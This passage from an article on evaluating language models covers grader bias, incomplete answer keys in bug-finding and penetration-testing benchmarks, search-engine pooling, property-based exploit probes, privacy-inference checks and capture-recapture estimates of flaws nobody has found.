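It can also fail when the grader's error rates differ between the models it marks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the lead Fiedler estimated with Mistral Large as the grader.

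| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The grader was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Sensitivity plus specificity was 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's. Correcting with the same error rates for both models gave a worse estimate than not correcting. Using separate rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from the human marks for each model and refines them with the grader's marks, put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

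The shared correction also failed in a less extreme case. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the grader's error rates didn't differ clearly between them. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model's answers before comparing the models, and making weaker claims when the grader's error rates are high or differ between models.

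The formula adjusts only the overall rate, so it can't show which answers the grader marked wrongly. It also treats the human marks as correct. In *PanCanBench*, a grader's estimated sensitivity and specificity could depend on which doctor's marks the tester used. If people mark answers against a faulty key, as in some of the physics tests, the corrected rate estimates how often the answers match that key, not how often they are right.

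## Scoring correct findings that no answer key lists

Counting every claim outside the answer key as false works only if the key is nearly complete. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large program or of the facts a person's posts reveal.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how large the resulting error can be for ordinary software bugs. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the same code. In the main comparison, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a listed bug. A panel of grader models, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running the code, examined 100 findings from each of nine models. The panel confirmed as real 84% of the findings that matched no listed bug.

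Suppose a model reports 100 findings. Eight match the key, and 84% of the other 92, or about 77, are real. The model's precision is 8% if every unmatched finding counts as false and about 85% if the real ones count as correct. The higher figure is less certain than it looks because it leaves out findings on which the panel reached no verdict. Paina and colleagues also graded 180 findings by hand. They or the panel were undecided on 49, and they agreed with the panel on 93% of the other 131.

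The strict rule also hid a difference between models. Precision against the key ranged only from 4.8% to 8.1%, but the panel confirmed 64–73% of the findings from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, compared with 89–95% for the other models. A user of one of those three would have to discard around three in ten findings, rather than about one in ten or fewer.

A low match rate is still informative, because the bugs maintainers fix show which ones matter to them. Paina and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor of the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score 26–47%, since many of those fixes would come after the 18 months. The models scored far below that. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs the models reported would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Before reviewing unmatched findings, a tester therefore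 has to decide whether to count all true findings or only those that also matter to someone.

### Reviewing findings and rescoring every system

Conde and colleagues, whose penetration-testing study appeared in May 2026, recommend that testers keep the answer key up to date. Experts periodically review the unmatched findings, add the real flaws to the key, and rewrite entries that are too vague or too narrow. A program then rescores the saved reports. To limit the work, the experts review only new kinds of unmatched finding and entries that keep matching several reports, and they don't do this after every experiment. Conde and colleagues expect the key to need less review as it improves, but they don't measure whether it does.

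Review should also remove bad entries. Answer keys in science and keys built from software history both contain errors. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their listed bugs by hand and rejected 12.

Every change to the answer key affects every system's score, including the scores of systems whose findings nobody reviewed. In an invented example, agents A and B each submit ten reports about a program with ten listed flaws. Each agent correctly reports six listed flaws and three real unlisted ones, and makes one false report. The three unlisted flaws that A finds are all different from the three that B finds.

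| Answer key | A's recall | A's precision | B's recall | B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 flaws | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After a review of A's reports only, 13 flaws | 69% | 90% | 46% | 60% |
| After a review of both agents' reports, 16 flaws | 56% | 90% | 56% | 90% |

The agents did equally well, but reviewing only A's reports puts A 23 points ahead on recall and 30 on precision. A developer who checks the unmatched findings of its own product but not its competitors' creates this bias even if it judges every finding correctly. Keeping B's old score wouldn't solve the problem, because B's 60% would be a share of ten flaws and A's 69% a share of 13.

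After the full review, each agent gets credit for three more flaws, but both agents' recall is lower than at the start because the longer key also includes flaws that the other agent found. Testers therefore can't use a score from before the key was updated to judge whether a newer agent has improved, unless they saved the older agent's reports and score them again with the updated key.

### How search-engine researchers handled the same problem

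People who test search engines have dealt with incomplete keys for decades. Their key lists the documents relevant to each query, but no one can read half a million documents for every query. The Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, therefore introduced pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that at least one of several search systems ranks near the top. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an account of a TREC exercise on COVID-19 literature, explains that most measures count unjudged documents as irrelevant.

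A new search system can score too low under this rule if it finds relevant documents that all the earlier systems missed. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested whether this had happened to neural search systems. They used a 1999 collection with about 525,000 documents and 50 queries. Its original assessors had judged 86,830 documents, drawn from the top 100 results of 71 systems.

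The researchers pooled the top 50 results from five newer systems, three of them neural, and from 52 systems from 1999 that hadn't contributed to the original pool. They included the old systems because judging documents from only a few systems could bias the key towards those systems. The assessors didn't know which system had found which document. Of the 3,842 documents without an earlier judgment, they marked 158 as relevant, or 4%.

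Voorhees and colleagues then scored all 134 systems with both the old key and the enlarged one. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means the same order. Most scores fell slightly with the enlarged key, as recall does in the example of agents A and B. The best system's score fell from 0.469 to 0.459 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Less thorough pools can be unfair. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, compared 11 search systems on each of four datasets. For each of six families of systems, they removed from the pool the documents that only that family had found and counted them as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems in total, ten of them on one dataset and none on another.

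They avoid these errors by having a grader model judge every document that a new system adds to the pool. Because the systems often found the same documents, reusing earlier judgments saved about two thirds of the work. The scores then depend on the grader model instead. A second model graded a sample with the same instructions. When the researchers reduced both models' grades to relevant or not relevant, the two agreed on 84–92% of the sample.

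Nelson and colleagues also show that once someone has judged all of a system's top results, its precision stays the same as the pool grows, but its recall can fall. Every system's recall is calculated from the same total of relevant documents, which can rise when other systems find more. On a single query, a larger total lowers every system's recall by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Their order by average recall over many queries can change, because the total may grow more for some queries than for others. In their tests, only pairs of systems that were practically tied switched places.

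Counting unlisted findings as wrong did little harm in the 1999 collection, where 4% of the newly judged documents were relevant. It was badly misleading in *PROBE*, where 84% of the unmatched findings with a verdict were real bugs. One likely reason is that 71 varied systems, some with people refining the searches, had contributed to the 1999 key, while the *PROBE* key came only from what maintainers had fixed. Most answer keys for open-ended work with language models probably resemble the *PROBE* key, since one group of people usually writes them.

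Testers who can't review every unmatched finding can treat the unjudged ones in any of three ways described in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015): count them as wrong, leave them out, or report a range. If an agent makes ten reports and six match the key, counting the other four as wrong gives a precision of 60%. Leaving them out gives 100%, which rewards unchecked claims. The range is 60–100%, which reflects the uncertainty but may be too wide to show which of two agents is more precise.

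Random sampling can narrow the range. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) uses it for search results, and it also works for findings. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 reports match the key, and experts review 100 of the other 900, chosen at random. If 84 of those are correct, the estimated number of correct reports is 100 + 0.84 × 900 = 856, which puts precision at about 86%, plus or minus 6 or 7 points. Experts have to review a separate sample for each agent, and the sample doesn't show which of the other 800 reports are correct.

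### Checking properties instead of listing flaws

*MobileCybench* defines what each of 13 Android apps must never allow and turns these rules into 495 executable checks, called probes, so it doesn't need to list flaws in advance. An agent gets two hours to attack an app and submits one attack. The evaluator runs the attack against a fresh copy of the app, then uses the probes to check whether the attack broke any rule.

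One of the apps belongs to Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door once the owner gets back with their phone. The server is supposed to accept location updates from this app alone. After the attack, a probe therefore checks whether the location stored on the server has changed. One agent discovered that any other app on the phone could send a false location, and it used this flaw to change the stored value. The probe detected the attack even though it contained no description of the flaw.

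Five agents made 500 attempts in total, and 124 of those attempts triggered a probe written for the particular app. The benchmark's general probes, which check for things like crashes and leaks of planted secrets, never triggered. They ran in only 80 of the 124 successful attempts, because the benchmark doesn't use them for remote attacks. A test with only general probes would have missed those 80 successes.

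Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, 12 of which maintainers have confirmed so far. The agents found 18 of the 23 in their scored attempts, along with one flaw that was already public. One flaw can set off several probes, and two flaws can set off the same probe, so the researchers identify the flaw an attack used by replaying the attack against repaired versions of the app, much as CyberGym does.

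When a probe doesn't trigger, that shows only that the submitted attack broke none of the rules its designers had thought of and could check, not that the app is safe. In a test with working attacks for 24 known flaws, the app-specific probes caught 19. Four of the other attacks had real effects that no probe was placed to detect, and the fifth needed a victim to open a malicious file during the test. Among the agents' scored attempts, 317 submitted attacks ran without triggering any probe, and some of those may also have had real effects.

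False alarms appear to be rarer. When the researchers ran a harmless program in place of an attack, no probe triggered in any of 25 settings. This doesn't rule out false alarms from an attack that changes a checked value without doing real harm. For this reason, the probes read the app's or server's data rather than the attacker's own messages and files.

Researchers still have to choose the properties, which took about 30 hours per app. They drew on source code, documentation and trial runs with agents, so their choices may favour the kinds of flaw those agents tend to find. Adding a probe later can create the same bias as reviewing one system's reports. If the researchers notice a gap while studying one agent's failed attack, they should look for gaps in the other agents' failures too. They can then use the saved attacks to rescore every agent without running it again.

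Checking for a broader property takes less work for each program but misses more bugs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) counts a bug if it crashes the Windows kernel. This requires no list of known bugs but, like CyberGym's crash tests, misses flaws that leak data without a crash. Testers also have to merge crashes caused by the same bug. One model's 431 crashes came from 116 distinct bugs.

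### Verifying claims about people and nature

No program can check whether someone drives through the centre of Melbourne, so privacy tests need evidence about the person. AgentDoxx used people whose identities the researchers already knew, so a tester can check any name a model produces. A reviewer who knows the person's identity may also be able to confirm claims that the answer key doesn't list, such as when a model infers that the writer once worked abroad and the person's own web page mentions it.

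A tester can also withhold facts. Suppose the writer of the hook-turn comment names their usual route to work in a different comment. The tester removes that comment, gives the model the rest, and checks anything it infers about the route against the removed comment. Software researchers can use later events in the same way. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) rolled the image-processing library Pillow back to an earlier version and used 21 flaws that became public afterwards. This method covers only what people eventually state or discover, so it is little help with subjects that people avoid.

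Controls can show whether a claim depends on the evidence, but not whether it is true. InferPriv compared replies written with and without the sensitive records. For an unlisted claim, a tester could give the model posts by other people and see whether it makes the same claim about them. If the model describes nine out of ten writers as anxious about work, that is a poor inference about any one of them, even when it is correct.

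In science, a tester can check a finding by repeating the analysis. *TruthInsightBench* did this with known results before admitting a study to the benchmark. It reproduced two main results from the data that the agents would receive, then repeated each analysis once with a different sample, once with a different method and once with a different definition of what it measured, for a total of eight checks per study and 320 across all 40 studies. The same procedure could test a claim that no published study contains. A claim that passes is less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice, but a fault in the original measurements would affect all the checks, so new data would be better evidence.

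Mathematics allows the most complete check. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program can verify that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, even if no answer key lists the theorem. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because the program will also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

Testers cannot check some inferences against a known answer. The hook-turn comment may suggest that its writer resents the intersection, would rather live elsewhere or posted mainly to get sympathy, but nobody can look up a belief or a motive. Testers could ask the writer, but people misremember their reasons, hide them or sometimes never knew them, and contacting an anonymous user would intrude on the privacy that the test is meant to study. A claim about a motive may predict something observable,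 such as further complaints about the same intersection, which would support the claim without ruling out other explanations.

A tester can report uncheckable claims separately, because counting them as false would penalise a model for making them and counting them as true would reward unfounded speculation. Suppose a free answer contains 20 claims, of which reviewers confirm nine, refute five and can't check six. Precision among the checkable claims is 9/14, or 64%. For the whole answer, it lies between 9/20 and 15/20, or 45% and 75%. Reviewers should decide which claims are checkable before they know which are right, because they might otherwise label errors as uncheckable.

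### Estimating what nobody has found

Reviewing findings can correct the precision score, but recall also depends on the items that no system has found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch has marks. A tester can similarly treat two runs of a model as two catches and use their overlap to estimate the total number of correct findings.

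Suppose two independent runs find 30 and 24 true items, and 18 items appear in both. The second run found 18 of the first run's 30 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the items, then its 24 items are 60% of the total, which must be 40. The general formula is

estimated total = (items in run 1 × items in run 2) / items in both

or 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the runs found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different items, so an estimated four remain. The first run's recall would be 30/40, or 75%.

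The estimate is uncertain even if all its assumptions hold. A standard 95% interval for these numbers reaches about 45, and the total can't be below 36, so up to about nine items could remain unfound. With very small counts, testers often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each count in the formula and subtracts one from the result. It changes little here, giving 39.8. If the runs had found five and four items with only one in common, it would lower the estimate from 20 to 14.

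The formula is reliable only if the reported items are real and the tester matches them correctly. If each run also included six false reports that the other run didn't, and the tester counted them, the estimate would rise to 36 × 30 / 18 = 60. Without the false reports, it would rise to 48 if the tester missed three of the 18 matches. The runs must also be independent. If the second run had access to the first run's findings and searched elsewhere, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would again be too high.

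With language models, the method is more likely to undercount. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that this happens when some items are easier to catch than others. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. The table shows what two runs would find on average.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 20 | 80 | 100 |
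| Chance that a run finds each one | 90% | 10% | |
| Found by each run | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Found by both runs | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Found by at least one run | 19.8 | 15.2 | 35 |

The formula gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 flaws, which suggests that about five are still unfound. The true total is 65. The runs agree mostly because both find the easy flaws, which makes their coverage look much better than it is. The counts are close to those in the first example, where the total might be 40, so a tester who sees only the two lists can't tell the two situations apart. As Theodoro points out, the estimate always rests on an assumption about how the lists depend on each other, which can't be tested from the data.

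Agents do favour the same easy flaws. In *MobileCybench*, three flaws account for 57 of the 124 successful attempts. When an agent succeeded twice on the same task and the researchers could identify the flaw used each time, it was the same flaw in 42 of 44 cases. Each attempt produces only one attack, so estimating the total from the overlap between two such successes would give 1 × 1 / 1, or one flaw in the app. In the audiobook app Audiobookshelf, 18 of the 19 successful attempts used the same flaw, but the agents found three different flaws in total.

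An estimate based on two scans can be too low, as ten identical scans of Pillow in *The History Is the Detector* show. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. On average, a second scan added 32 new findings and a third added 18 more. If a typical scan has 136 findings, two scans share about 104, and the formula gives a total of 178. But three scans together would already contain 186.

More scans wouldn't have found everything either. The scanner first picks out suspicious pieces of code, and a model examines only those. Of the 21 flaws in Pillow that became public later, five were in code that the first step picked out. The model couldn't have found the other 16 however many times it ran, and no estimate based on the overlap between scans could include them.

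Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Paina and colleagues sorted the listed bugs by how many times GPT-5.6 Luna found them in nine of its ten runs. Other models found 5% of the bugs that none of the nine runs found and 87% of those that all nine found. Two models' lists can therefore overlap heavily because both models miss the same bugs. A person, or a tool that runs the program instead of reading it, may provide a more useful second list. In the 1999 search collection, most of the relevant documents that only one participant found came from searches with human involvement.

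Keeping only the findings that appear in several runs raises precision but can discard real flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security software, models repeated the same scan five times. Of the findings that the company's own scanner had also listed, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the other findings. Half of those other findings appeared only once. Some of these are probably mistakes, but some may be real flaws that are hard to find, and repeating the scan can't separate the two.

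With rare findings, there may be no useful total to estimate. Paina and colleagues found that their repeated runs fitted well with a model that has a stable core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones. Evidence from security research is mixed on whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, describes one study of mature software that found no clear decline and another that found fewer flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. The review also cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. This small overlap suggests that many flaws remain, but it can't show how many, because the people looking for them don't all search the same software or publish what they find.
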